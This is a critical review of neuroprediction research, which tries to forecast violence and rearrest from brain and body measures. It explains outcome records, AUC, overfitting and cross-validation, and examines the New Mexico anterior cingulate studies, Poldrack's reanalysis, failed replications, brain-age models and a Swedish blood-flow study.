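# Predicting violence, reoffending and antisocial behavior from brain measures

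## What is measured, what is predicted and how a prediction is tested

Neuroprediction is the attempt to forecast a person's behavior from measures of brain structure or activity. The behavior covered here is violence, rearrest and other antisocial conduct. Some researchers add measures of the body, such as heart rate. Judges, parole boards and secure hospitals already forecast such behavior when they decide on bail, sentences or release dates. They rely on interviews, criminal records and scored checklists, and they are often wrong. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* (Tortora, Meynen and colleagues, 2020) describes the hope that brain data and machine learning together could make these forecasts more accurate and perhaps point to treatments.

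*Violence on the Brain* (Pustilnik, 2009) traces that hope to the anatomist Franz Josef Gall, the founder of phrenology, who worked out much of the theory by examining criminals' heads. Phrenologists proposed to identify future offenders by skull shape, and in an 1853 murder case the Ohio Supreme Court turned to phrenology when it considered whether a housekeeper was criminally responsible. Later in the century the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso opened a notorious murderer's skull, thought the brain resembled a lower animal's, and based the theory of the "born criminal" on this. Other anatomists dissected criminals' brains and found no systematic difference, but Lombroso's followers kept the theory. In the mid-twentieth century surgeons tried to control violence by destroying parts of the brain. Researchers recorded murderers' brain waves as early as 1949, and the scanning studies that started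 the modern field appeared in the mid-1990s, according to the review *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence* (2026).

A much more speculative use involves brain emulation, meaning a software model that copies a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If someone did, whoever held the resulting file could run many copies of it, and a violent or manipulative disposition in the template, the person whose brain was scanned, might appear in all of them. That is a reason to screen candidates before the scan. Errors in copying could also change the emulation's dispositions, which is a reason to screen the emulation itself.

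### Explaining, correlating and predicting

Explanation, correlation and prediction are easily confused, but they require different evidence. An explanation of violence identifies a cause in the brain, meaning that changing it would change the conduct. To find a correlation with past violence, researchers need only scan people who have been violent and people who have not, and compare the averages. To test a prediction, they must scan people first and then record who commits violence. Hamaker, Mulder and van IJzendoorn (2020), in *Description, prediction and causation*, add that researchers must test the model on people whose data were not used to build it.

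Much of the brain research on violence is correlational. *Evil's Anatomy* (2026), a review, lists findings of smaller volume in violent people's prefrontal cortex (the front of the brain, active in planning and self-control), amygdala (a small, deep structure involved in emotion) and many other regions. A parole board can learn little from such averages about the person in front of it. The scans came after the violence, so head injuries, drugs or years in prison may account for part of the difference. *Individual-level deviations from normative brain morphology in violence, psychosis, and psychopathy* (2025) points out that findings vary from study to study, and that comparing group means ignores how much violent people differ from one another. In-Mind's *Minority report* (2026) gives the extreme case of John Wayne Gacy, who murdered at least 33 boys and young men and whose brain showed nothing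 abnormal when it was examined after his death.

A good explanation also does not guarantee a good forecast. Hamaker and colleagues note that, with a limited sample, a simple model can predict better than the model that correctly describes the causes, because chance variation in the sample distorts the estimates the correct model needs. A brain marker could therefore help predict violence without causing it, and a cause of violence could be too weak or too rare to improve prediction.

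### What counts as the outcome

Researchers seldom observe the violence they want to predict, so they count events that police, courts or hospital staff recorded. Recidivism means committing a new offense, but most studies measure rearrest instead.

Measured reoffending rates depend heavily on which record a study uses. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) reports that, within five years of leaving prison in 34 US states in 2012, 70.8% of people had a new arrest, 54.4% had a conviction for a new crime, and 45.8% had returned to prison. Only 28.3% had an arrest for a violent offense. A model that predicts rearrest well may therefore be predicting mostly arrests for theft, drug possession and parole violations.

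Each record of reoffending has its own errors. Rearrest misses crimes that nobody reported or solved, and includes people who did nothing. Reconviction excludes many of these innocent people, but also guilty people whom prosecutors could not convict. Return to prison mixes new crimes with broken rules, such as a missed meeting or a failed drug test. In a California analysis that the National Academies cite, 35% of more than 265,000 parole violations involved no alleged crime. Whichever record they use, researchers can only follow people who were released. They cannot observe what a detained person would have done if released, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, call the selective label problem.

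Recorded reoffending also depends on policing, because the chance of arrest varies with where a person lives and the type of crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) examines a much-studied dataset from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and finds a gap of 12% to 19% in recorded recidivism between Black people and otherwise similar white people. It treats biased arrests as the likely cause. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) looked at nearly 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states. They found that for assault and robbery, police generally arrested white offenders at higher rates than Black offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in jurisdictions with larger shares of Black offenders. Both results can be right, because police have far more discretion over drug and traffic offenses than over robberies.

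A model trained to predict rearrest from brain scans will be skewed if the arrest data are skewed, because it learns from the arrests as much as from the scans. Tortora and colleagues suggest that scans may have an advantage over police files because scans do not reflect human bias, but the arrests used to train the model still can.

Data on violence inside an institution usually come from staff incident reports. Staff see more of what happens on a ward than police see of what happens in a city, but definitions of violence can be broad. The main analysis in *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* (2025), for example, puts threats and assaults into one category. Results from a ward also may not apply to violence in the community. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) kept violence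 in the two settings separate because its frequency and main risk factors differ between them.

Some brain studies try to estimate a person's score on the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) rather than predict an event. Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, manipulation and persistent antisocial conduct. An examiner uses an interview and records to score the checklist from 0 to 40. Factor 1 covers the callous traits, and factor 2 covers the impulsive and antisocial conduct. Because past misconduct raises the score, a scan-based estimate that matches it may only reproduce information already in the person's records.

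### Measures of the brain and body

Structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the brain's anatomy, and software uses the images to calculate the volume of a region or the thickness of the cortex. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, while a person does a task or lies at rest. The blood responds seconds after the nerve cells do, so fMRI is better at showing where activity occurred than when. The 2013 study of rearrest among New Mexico prisoners used fMRI to measure activity in the anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that is active when people notice errors or conflicting responses.

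Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to detect electrical activity within milliseconds, but it locates the source poorly. In a blood-flow scan, such as single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT), a technician injects a small amount of radioactive tracer and the scanner maps where it collects. Positron emission tomography (PET) also uses a tracer and can show how much energy different brain regions use.

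Heart rate and skin conductance are far cheaper to measure but give less information about any particular part of the brain. Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become active, so researchers can use it to gauge how strongly someone reacts to a loud noise or to a signal that one is coming.

### Existing tools and how well they do

Any brain measure has to compete with risk assessment tools, which are scored checklists for estimating the chance of reoffending. Ogonah and colleagues put their number at more than 400. The items may be static, such as age at first offense or past convictions, or dynamic, meaning they can change, such as drug use and employment. The scoring is mostly simple arithmetic. For example, the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors.

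An example helps explain the terms that describe how well a tool predicts. Suppose a hospital discharges 100 patients and 20 of them later commit a violent offense.

- The base rate, the share of the group who show the behavior, is 20%.
- If the tool had flagged 15 of those 20, its sensitivity is 75%.
- If it had cleared 60 of the 80 harmless patients, its specificity is also 75%.
- It flagged 35 people in all and was right about 15, so its positive predictive value is 43%.

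A test's positive predictive value could fall sharply in a group where violence is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, because false alarms would make up a larger share of its positive results. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives a base rate of 2% to 5% for violent rearrest before trial in most US jurisdictions, compared with 20% to 30% for rearrest of any kind.

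Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that turn out right, is a poor guide when the base rate is low. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the tool gives a random reoffender a higher score than a random non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At 0.70, the reoffender scores higher in 70 of 100 such pairs. The AUC measures only ranking, not calibration, which is whether about 30% of the people given a 30% risk actually reoffend.

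Existing tools have middling AUCs. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 11 tools. In independent studies with more than 500 people, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, and the PCL-R had a pooled AUC of 0.62. For patients leaving secure hospitals, Ogonah and colleagues found pooled AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72 for violent reoffending. *Risk assessment at the policing stage* (Burghart, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.67 for tools that police use, across 29 studies and 256,125 people. In a meta-analysis by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), tools still predicted better than professionals who judged without one.

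Even the middling figures may be too high. Fazel and colleagues found that small studies, and studies with a tool's developers among the authors, typically overstated performance. Only two of the 36 studies they reviewed reported calibration, and in one of those the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

A brain scan should be judged by its incremental validity, which is the accuracy it adds to existing predictors. If a checklist alone has an AUC of 0.70 and the checklist plus a scan has 0.72, the scan has added 0.02, however accurate it is by itself. A scan that only detects youth or heavy drug use adds nothing, because the checklist already includes both. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (2026) cites one study in which accuracy was 68% to 75% using factors such as prior convictions, cannabis use and reactive aggression,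 and 72% to 80% when biological measures were added. The two ranges overlap, so the gain could be small.

### Overfitting and cross-validation

A brain scan yields thousands of numbers per person, but few studies can afford to scan thousands of people. This raises the risk of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in one sample and then fails to predict outcomes in another.

If 1,000 fake brain measures each labeled 20 released prisoners as high or low risk by coin flip, about 21 of the measures would, by luck alone, be right about whether a prisoner was rearrested in at least 15 of the 20 cases. The best measure would probably be right in at least 17. A researcher who picked out that measure could report 85% accuracy, but it would be right for only about 10 of 20 new prisoners.

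Researchers usually use cross-validation to check whether a model works on people who weren't used to build it. For example, the researcher sets aside four of the 20 prisoners, builds the model on the other 16, tests it on the four, and repeats this until every prisoner has been in the test group. The researcher must choose the measure afresh in each round, using only the 16. If the researcher picks the best of the 1,000 measures using all 20 prisoners before cross-validating, the test cases have already influenced the model, and it will look more accurate than it is.

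Even when done properly, cross-validation is unreliable in small samples. Tortora and colleagues warn that it can give highly variable and inflated estimates, and they cite a recommendation to use at least several hundred observations. A stronger check is external validation, which tests the model on people from another place or a later time. In *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026) did this for a Swedish checklist called FoVOx, using 767 patients discharged from hospital between 2014 and 2023.

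Few machine-learning models have been tested that way. *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry* (Watts, de Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine studies of such models and found an AUC of 0.816, well above the usual figure for checklists. The gap can't all be read as progress, because many of the models in the review had no external validation. The only model that used brain scans drew on 44 patients and had no separate test group.

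## Anterior cingulate activity and rearrest in New Mexico prisoners

The best-known attempt to predict rearrest from brain activity is *Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues, 2013). The researchers scanned 96 men in two New Mexico state prisons before their release and then checked arrest records. Men whose anterior cingulate responded weakly to their own mistakes in a button-pressing task tended to be rearrested sooner. The study had more than twice as many people as the 44-patient model, but it also lacked a separate test group. Its senior author, the psychologist Kent Kiehl, had earlier testified about a murderer's brain scan at a death penalty hearing.

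Unlike in most brain research on violence, the researchers scanned the prisoners first and then tracked who was rearrested. They also released their data in a spreadsheet, so outsiders could check the result within weeks.

### The task and the brain measure

Each man did a go/no-go task in a mobile MRI scanner. A letter appeared every one to three seconds, for a quarter of a second, and he had to press a button for every X but not for any K. Because 84% of the letters were X's, pressing became a habit, and the men wrongly pressed for about a quarter of the K's.

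That comes to roughly 20 mistakes per man over the 492 letters. A man's brain score is the response in his anterior cingulate after a mistake minus the response after a correct press, so it is an average over about 20 mistakes, and fewer for the more careful men. He pressed the button in both cases, so the subtraction should remove the activity from moving his finger.

Aharoni and colleagues chose the brain region in advance. They used scans of 102 healthy non-offenders from around Hartford, Connecticut, who had done the same task, to find the point in the anterior cingulate that responded most strongly to mistakes, and drew a sphere with a 14-millimeter radius around it. This guarded against overfitting because they did not use the prisoners' arrests to choose the region. They also picked a comparison region that the task does not engage, further forward in the frontal lobes.

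The researchers chose the anterior cingulate because of a theory that people learn from errors through this region, which relays error signals from other parts of the brain to the motor areas, which then adjust the next action. On this theory, someone with a weak relay would keep repeating actions that turn out badly. The researchers cite patients who became disinhibited, apathetic or aggressive after damage to the region, and an experiment in which healthy adults with stronger responses there controlled their later actions better. Among the prisoners, lower activity was weakly linked to more mistakes on the task. After adjusting for age, activity explained only 4% of the variation in error rates.

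The men were 20 to 52 years old. The researchers excluded anyone with a traumatic brain injury, psychosis or an IQ of 70 or below. Of the men they assessed, 87% met the criteria for dependence on at least one drug, and 20% scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, the usual threshold for psychopathy.

A background-check company searched national, state and county records up to the summer of 2011, which gave an average follow-up of 34.5 months. About 53% of the men had at least one new arrest, not counting minor parole and probation violations. Police arrested only nine for a violent offense, which the authors judged too few to analyze. The best-known study in the neuroprediction of crime therefore has no result on violence.

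### Reading the survival model

The men left prison at different times, so a simple count of arrests is misleading because some men were followed for longer than others. Going 40 months without an arrest is stronger evidence that a man will not reoffend than going 12 months. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study time until death, accounts for these differences by using each man's record for as long as he was followed.

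Aharoni and colleagues used a form called Cox regression. It models the hazard, which is the rate of new arrests at a given moment among men who have had none so far:

hazard at time *t* = baseline hazard at time *t* × exp(*b* × activity)

All the men share the same baseline arrest rate, which can change over the months. The model multiplies this baseline by a factor that depends on a man's brain activity and stays constant over time. The hazard ratio, exp(*b*), is the factor for one extra unit of activity. A ratio of 1 means no relation, and a ratio below 1 means that men with more activity have fewer arrests per month at risk. With activity as the only predictor, *b* was −0.33, which gives a hazard ratio of 0.72, or a 28% lower arrest rate for each extra unit of activity.

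| Predictors in the model | Arrests counted | Hazard ratio per unit of activity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity alone | Any felony | 0.72 | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| Activity and seven others | Any felony | 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.76 |
| Activity and seven others | Nonviolent felony | 0.41 | 0.26 to 0.67 |

Activity in the comparison region did not predict rearrest (p = 0.20), which counts against the idea that the rearrested men had weaker signals throughout the brain.

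These ratios are per unit of scanner signal, so 0.51 does not compare a typical low-activity man with a typical high-activity man. The paper's summary that low activity roughly doubled the odds of rearrest also makes the difference sound larger than it is in the raw figures. Of the men below the median for activity, 60% had a new arrest, compared with 46% of those above it.

If each half had 48 men, 29 men in the low-activity half and 22 in the high-activity half were arrested. A parole board that predicted arrest only for the low-activity men would have been correct for 55 of the 96 men, or 57%. Predicting arrest for everyone would have been correct for 51. The scan would therefore have added four correct predictions, among the same men whose scores set the dividing line.

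### Why the effect grew when other predictors went in

Adding seven other predictors to the model moved the hazard ratio for anterior cingulate activity further from 1, from 0.72 to 0.51. Normally a new marker looks weaker after familiar predictors are added, because they share some of the same information. The added predictors were age at release, PCL-R factor 1, PCL-R factor 2, the interaction between the two factors, alcohol abuse or dependence, drug abuse or dependence, and each man's error rate on the task.

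One possible reason is suppression, in which one predictor hides part of another's effect. If men with higher activity also happened to be younger, their youth would raise their arrests while their higher activity was associated with fewer, and the raw comparison would understate the effect of activity. *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, Allen's 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Aharoni supervised, found this pattern in a later sample of 290 men, where those with higher activity were younger and scored higher on factor 2. It is doubtful that age had this effect in the 2013 study, though, because the blogger neurocritic (2013) noted that significance fell further after controlling for age at release.

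Missing data may also explain some of the change from 0.72 to 0.51. Ten of the 96 men had not completed some of the assessments, and a Cox model ordinarily drops anyone with a missing value. The published fit statistics confirm that the two models covered different men. With all predictors removed, the models should fit equally badly if they covered the same men, but the statistics imply misfit values of 418 for the activity-only model and 346 for the fuller one. Refitting the activity-only model to the men with complete data would allow a clean comparison.

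The fuller model was also large for its sample. With eight predictors and at most 51 men arrested, it had about six arrests per predictor, and a common rule of thumb is ten. Coefficients from such a model can vary considerably from sample to sample. The researchers checked stability by bootstrapping, or refitting the model to thousands of random samples redrawn from the same men. That shows whether a few unusual men drive the result, but not how well the model would predict rearrest in other men.

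Aharoni and colleagues' model had no separate score for criminal history, which is usually one of the best predictors of reoffending. They explain that previous arrests already count toward factor 2, which is true, but factor 2 mixes them with impulsivity, early behavior problems and much else. They also did not compare the scan with any risk assessment tool that courts use. The study therefore shows incremental validity only over a short list of predictors that the researchers chose. Even age and factor 2, both on that list, fell just short of significance for felonies overall, though this reflects the small sample more than any weakness in age as a predictor.

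"We are skeptical that emerging neurobiological markers could ever independently outperform these existing tools," the researchers wrote, though they thought such markers might improve estimates when combined with other risk factors. If courts ever admitted the markers, the researchers expected them to be used in decisions with a low standard of proof, such as access to treatment, rather than in sentencing.

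### Poldrack's reanalysis and the authors' reply

Within weeks, the psychologist Russell Poldrack downloaded the data and reanalyzed it in a blog post, *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?* (Poldrack, 2013). With help from the statistician Jeanette Mumford, he first reproduced the published Cox result. They then cross-validated the model, which the paper had not done, by leaving out a tenth of the men at a time. They ran the whole procedure 100 times, dividing the men differently each time.

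They scored the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of an event and what happened, counting an arrest as 1 and no arrest as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Over the 48 months after release, a model that gave every man the same survival curve scored 0.214. Adding anterior cingulate activity lowered the score to 0.207, and adding age as well lowered it to 0.203.

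The scan improved predictions for men whose data were not used to fit the model, mostly from the 20th month on, but it reduced the error by only about 3%. Even this comparison favored the scan, because the rival model used no information about the men. Poldrack called the gain "exceedingly small" and pointed out that some unmeasured fact about the men's behavior or background might predict rearrest as well.

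The New Mexico group replied in 2014 with an accuracy analysis of the same men, and thanked Poldrack for the comments that had prompted it. The analysis used a shorter list of predictors: age at release, the two PCL-R factors and their interaction. Allen reports the result as more than 75% with the anterior cingulate in the model and 68% without it. Allen calls this "positive predictive accuracy" but defines it as the AUC, so the first figure does not mean that three quarters of the men the model flagged were rearrested.

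An AUC of 0.75 would equal the best that Fazel and colleagues found for sentencing tools in large independent studies. But those tools were tested on people whose data had not been used to develop them. The 2014 paper described its analysis as a test of how well the predictions would generalize to new observations. When a blog reader asked about that analysis, Poldrack replied that it did not fully address the problem because, unlike the reanalysis, it did not examine out-of-sample prediction.

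Poldrack and several colleagues returned to the subject in *Predicting Violent Behavior* (2018), a review that evaluates the neuroprediction studies and recommends ways to make later ones more valid. Allen cites the review's call for replication in new samples. No such replication appeared for several years, because the follow-up papers studied the same prisoners.

### More measurements on the same men

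Steele, Claus and colleagues (2015) added EEG in *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest*. The 45 men in their sample came from the original 96 and had also done the go/no-go task in a separate EEG session. Twenty-four of the 45 were rearrested.

EEG records two responses to a mistake: a negative dip about 50 milliseconds after the wrong press and a positive wave at 200 to 400 milliseconds. Some researchers take the positive wave as a sign that the person has consciously registered the error. The dip was about the same size in both groups, but the positive wave was larger in the men with new arrests. Anterior cingulate activity, the original marker, did not significantly predict arrest by itself in this smaller group (p = 0.161). With the EEG component and the other predictors in the model, its hazard ratio was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.43 to 1.83, a range that includes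 both a halving and a near doubling of the arrest rate.

The paper's headline number is 83.33%, and its abstract presents this as the accuracy with which the model predicted rearrest. It is the share of arrested men whom the best model identified. The same model correctly cleared 70.59% of the others, and its overall accuracy was 78.05%, or 32 of 41 men. (Four of the 45 dropped out of this analysis.)

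Even the 78% figure is probably too high. The model was a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. Steele and colleagues cross-validated each version by leaving out one man at a time and tuning the program without his data. But they tried 11 combinations of predictors and emphasized the one that did best, and cross-validation doesn't correct for that selection. The best combination used only brain measures. Adding age, PCL-R scores, and drug and alcohol history cut the number of correct forecasts from 32 to 30, which is more typical of noise than of real information.

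Accuracy also depended on the method. Logistic regression, a simpler model, classified only 27 of 41 men correctly using the same two kinds of brain measure, with an AUC of 0.658. The two sets of results do not quite match, because the support vector machine's percentages imply 24 arrested men and 17 others, while the paper's logistic regressions list 21 and 20.

Later works differ in which figure they cite. Allen's dissertation gives 83%, and *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* gives 78%. Steele and colleagues warned against using their findings to judge an individual's risk.

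In the second chapter, Allen used scans of 442 other prisoners, about two thirds of them women, to locate the error response in offenders rather than in healthy volunteers. The response peaked about 9 millimeters from the original location. Allen measured activity at the new peak in 95 of the original 96 men and found that it predicted nonviolent rearrest. At 12 months, the AUC rose from 0.676 to 0.715 with anterior cingulate activity and to 0.702 with activity in the insula, a nearby region that also responds to errors.

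The data from the 442 prisoners strengthen the case for choosing this region, but the evidence about prediction still comes from the same men and the same arrests. The third chapter examined connections between brain regions at rest in 91 of these men. Separately, *Age of gray matters*, by Kiehl, Anderson and colleagues, used brain aging to predict recidivism.

### Tests in new people

Allen's fourth chapter reports the test that the critics had asked for. Allen applied the original region, task and type of model to new prisoners from the same New Mexico program and looked for felony arrests within four years. Among 213 men, more than twice as many as in 2013, anterior cingulate activity did not predict felony arrest, nor did it predict nonviolent or violent arrests when Allen analyzed them separately. Age and both PCL-R factors did predict felony arrest, so the sample was large enough to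 detect ordinary risk factors.

Among 248 women, anterior cingulate activity did not predict felony arrest in general. It did predict nonviolent arrest, but in the reverse direction, with more arrests among women with higher activity. The p value was 0.046 on a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect in one direction only. The usual two-tailed test would double it to about 0.09, above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. Adding the scan raised the AUC at six months from 0.681 to 0.695.

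Allen suggests that error responses may work differently in men and women, citing earlier research that linked stronger responses to less impulsivity in men and more in women. That could be right, but it is an after-the-fact explanation, and Allen's data provide little support for it because activity was not significantly related to any of the other impulsivity-related measures among the 248 women.

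The dissertation's abstract is more favorable to the model than these results are, reporting modest support for predicting felonies in women and violent felonies in men. The result for men appears only without the four-year limit. Men with low activity were then 1.27 times as likely to have a violent arrest, with a one-tailed p value of 0.082. This analysis is not a fully independent test because Allen also included new records of violent arrests among the 2013 prisoners, which probably explains why it has 290 men instead of 213.

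*Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women* (Allen, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) later reported on the women separately. Kiehl is also a coauthor of this paper, so it comes from the same research group. Because the dissertation found the reverse pattern in women, a parole board could not apply to them the 2013 rule that low activity means higher risk.

The larger samples also raise a problem for the error-monitoring theory. The task works very reliably. In both men and women, mistakes activated all 32 brain regions listed in an earlier study of healthy adults. But the strength of the men's anterior cingulate response had no significant relation to their answers on a standard impulsivity questionnaire or to their history of alcohol and drug abuse, and men with stronger responses scored higher on factor 2. If a strong response reflects good self-control, these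 men should have been less impulsive and scored lower on factor 2.

A separate group in Rotterdam also failed to find the effect. They followed 127 men aged 18 to 27 who were starting a day-treatment program, most of them with criminal records, and placed the sphere in almost the same spot. Over a median of 31 months, 61 of the men had a new arrest. Anterior cingulate activity did not predict which men were rearrested, and Allen cites the study as a null result. The result shows that the marker does not carry over easily from one group of offenders to another. It does not prove that the 2013 finding was a fluke, because the Rotterdam men were younger than the New Mexico prisoners and were not in prison, and the scanner and the details of the task differed.

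The EEG results also conflicted. A weaker early dip predicted arrest in Rotterdam, but Steele and colleagues had found no such link. The later positive wave tended to be smaller in the Rotterdam men arrested for serious offenses, but it was larger in the arrested men in New Mexico.

This Dutch study is also the source of the gain in accuracy that reviewers quote for biological measures. On a version of the AUC, accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.72 for any offense and from 0.75 to 0.80 for serious offenses. The researchers chose their predictors and scored their models on the same 127 men, so the gain may be smaller in other samples. None of the gain came from the fMRI scan. The biological measures in the final models were the two EEG responses and resting heart rate, which are all far cheaper to record than fMRI.

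## Brain age and machine-learning classifiers

Men commit fewer crimes as they get older, so age is one of the best predictors of rearrest. Kiehl and colleagues in New Mexico cite national figures suggesting that a 25-year-old leaving prison is about 25% more likely to return within five years than a comparable 35-year-old. But some 25-year-olds pose a much lower risk than others. The researchers thought this might be partly because brains mature at different speeds, so they tested whether structural brain scans could predict rearrest better than age.

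The researchers started with brain age, the age a statistical model estimates from a person's brain scan. Others had already linked it to mental decline and earlier death.

### How a brain-age model works

To estimate brain age, researchers begin with scans of many people of known age. Software picks out the gray matter, which contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, and warps each scan to a common shape so that the same point can be compared across people. Kiehl and colleagues did this for 1,332 male offenders aged 12 to 65, none of whom were in the rearrest study.

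A scan still has far too many measurements for one model, so the researchers reduced them with independent component analysis, which finds sets of regions where gray matter tends to be high or low together. Each set is a component, and each person gets a score for it. The researchers extracted 30 components from gray matter volume and 30 from gray matter density.

A regression then finds the weights that best convert the scores into ages:

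predicted age = *a* + *b*₁ × score₁ + *b*₂ × score₂ + …

The researchers kept 19 volume components, which together explained 68.2% of the variation in age, and 19 density components, which explained 71.0%.

The last step is usually to apply the weights to a new person's brain measures and subtract the person's real age from the predicted age. A 30-year-old with a predicted age of 26 has a gap of minus four years. That could mean his brain has matured late, or it could be the model's error.

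Kiehl and colleagues skipped this last step and predicted rearrest directly from the component scores, so their results are about gray matter in a few regions that change with age rather than any man's overall brain age.

The rearrest sample was 93 of the 96 men from the 2013 study; the other three had moved too much during their structural scans. In these 93 men, the volume components explained 59.0% of the variation in age, the density components 67.1%, and all 38 together 75.0%. If the researchers refitted the weights to these men, as their wording suggests, the 75.0% is inflated, because 38 columns of random numbers would have explained about 41%.

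### Predicting rearrest from gray matter

A machine-learning program searched the 38 components for those that best separated the 50 rearrested men from the other 43, and selected seven. Two were volume components, in the temporal pole (the front tip of the temporal lobe) and the inferior temporal gyrus (along the lobe's lower edge). The other five were density components, in the temporal pole again, two parietal areas, the cerebellum and the occipital lobe. The researchers also mention the amygdala in the abstract, but the program selected neither of the components they label as containing it.

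They then put the selected components into Cox models of time to rearrest. The "other predictors" below are those in the fuller 2013 model, including anterior cingulate activity but not age. The AIC measures misfit and adds a penalty for each extra predictor, so lower is better.

| Predictors in the model | Variation explained | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Actual age | 3.2% | 405.6 |
| Two volume components | 12.5% | 398.2 |
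| Five density components | 17.0% | 399.3 |
| Actual age and other predictors | 20.0% | 340.4 |
| Volume components and other predictors | 25.2% | 337.2 |
| Volume components, actual age and other predictors | 32.6% | 330.4 |
| Density components and other predictors | 32.4% | 334.7 |
| Density components, actual age and other predictors | 35.9% | 332.3 |

As in the 2013 study, the larger models left out men with missing scores, so comparisons are fair only within the first three rows or within the last five.

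Kiehl and colleagues emphasize that the brain measures explained almost four times as much as actual age. But they chose the brain components based on which of these 93 men were rearrested, then tested those components on the same men. The program used cross-validation while searching for components, but the final Cox models were not cross-validated. Actual age was not selected this way, so the comparison favored the brain measures. Age was also an unusually weak predictor in this sample, since its link with rearrest was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.044).

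The researchers also concluded that actual age was unnecessary once the brain measures were in the model. But in their own results, adding actual age improved both the volume model and the density model, and age was a significant predictor in each.

Actual age mattered more after the researchers added the volume components to the model. It should have mattered less if the brain measures were a more precise version of age. Each extra year of age was associated with a 4% lower arrest rate before this change and a 7% lower rate afterward. Oddly, rearrested men also had less gray matter in the inferior temporal component, which counts toward an older brain in the age model. A single weight among 19 overlapping components is hard to interpret, but this doesn't look like a measure of immaturity. The scans may have picked up something about the men that has little to do with aging, or just noise.

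### Replacing a predictor that costs nothing

A parole board already knows each person's exact age for free, while a brain scan costs about $1,000 an hour (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022, *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*). Scans also don't work for everyone. Kiehl and colleagues excluded about 10% of their volunteers for reasons such as head injury and a history of psychosis.

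A scan is therefore worth its cost only if it improves on prediction from age alone. Adding the volume components to age raised the variation explained from 20.0% to 32.6%, which would be a large gain if it held up in men whose arrests had played no part in choosing the components. Kiehl and colleagues don't report a figure for such men. They accept that age is far simpler and cheaper to measure, but suggest that the extra precision might justify the cost of a scan when the stakes are high, such as in the civil commitment of dangerous sex offenders. They expect that different groups of offenders will need separate models.

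### Blood flow in Swedish forensic patients

The 44-patient model in the review by Watts and colleagues comes from *Prediction of recidivism in a long-term follow-up of forensic psychiatric patients* (Delfin, Krona and colleagues, 2019) and used blood flow rather than anatomy. The patients were from the Malmö area, and Swedish courts had sent them to psychiatric care after a crime. They had SPECT scans as part of their court-ordered assessments, so the scans came before the outcomes. The patients were 20 to 79 years old, five were women, and about two thirds had a psychotic disorder.

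Over an average time at risk of ten years, courts convicted 16 of the 44 patients of a new crime. Only seven committed a violent one. The ten years overstate patients' opportunity to reoffend, because the researchers counted from admission and patients spent an average of almost five years in care.

Delfin and colleagues used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a patient's data, such as whether the patient was under a certain age at the first offense, and then gives a forecast. Each of the 10,000 trees was built from a random sample of about two thirds of the patients, and each test used a predictor chosen from a few randomly selected ones. This randomness makes the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel out. The forecast for each patient is the majority vote of the trees built without that patient's data.

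The baseline model used ordinary risk factors. There are eight in the abstract, but nine in the methods section: age, age at first crime, psychopathic traits, sex, substance use disorder, cluster B personality disorder (a group that includes antisocial and borderline personality disorder), education, mental disorder in a close relative, and previous convictions. The extended model added resting blood flow in eight brain regions: the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes and the cerebellum, each on the left and right.

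| Measure | Risk factors only | Risk factors and blood flow |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | 64% (48% to 78%) | 82% (67% to 92%) |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 75% |
| Specificity | 64% | 86% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 73% |
| Scaled Brier score (higher is better) | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The extended model correctly classified only eight more patients than the baseline model, two of them reoffenders and six non-reoffenders. Delfin and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the AUCs, but a standard formula gives roughly 0.52 to 0.86 for the baseline model and 0.67 to 0.95 for the extended one. The overlap means that the true gain could be anything from trivial to very large, but it does not rule out a real improvement, since both models classified the same patients.

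This study was more careful than the brain-age study in that the researchers chose the eight regions to cover most of the brain, without looking at who had reoffended. Adding the patients' medication to the model barely changed the result. But the researchers did not test the model on patients from another hospital or period, and they treated reconviction as a yes-or-no outcome even though nine patients died and one was deported during the follow-up.

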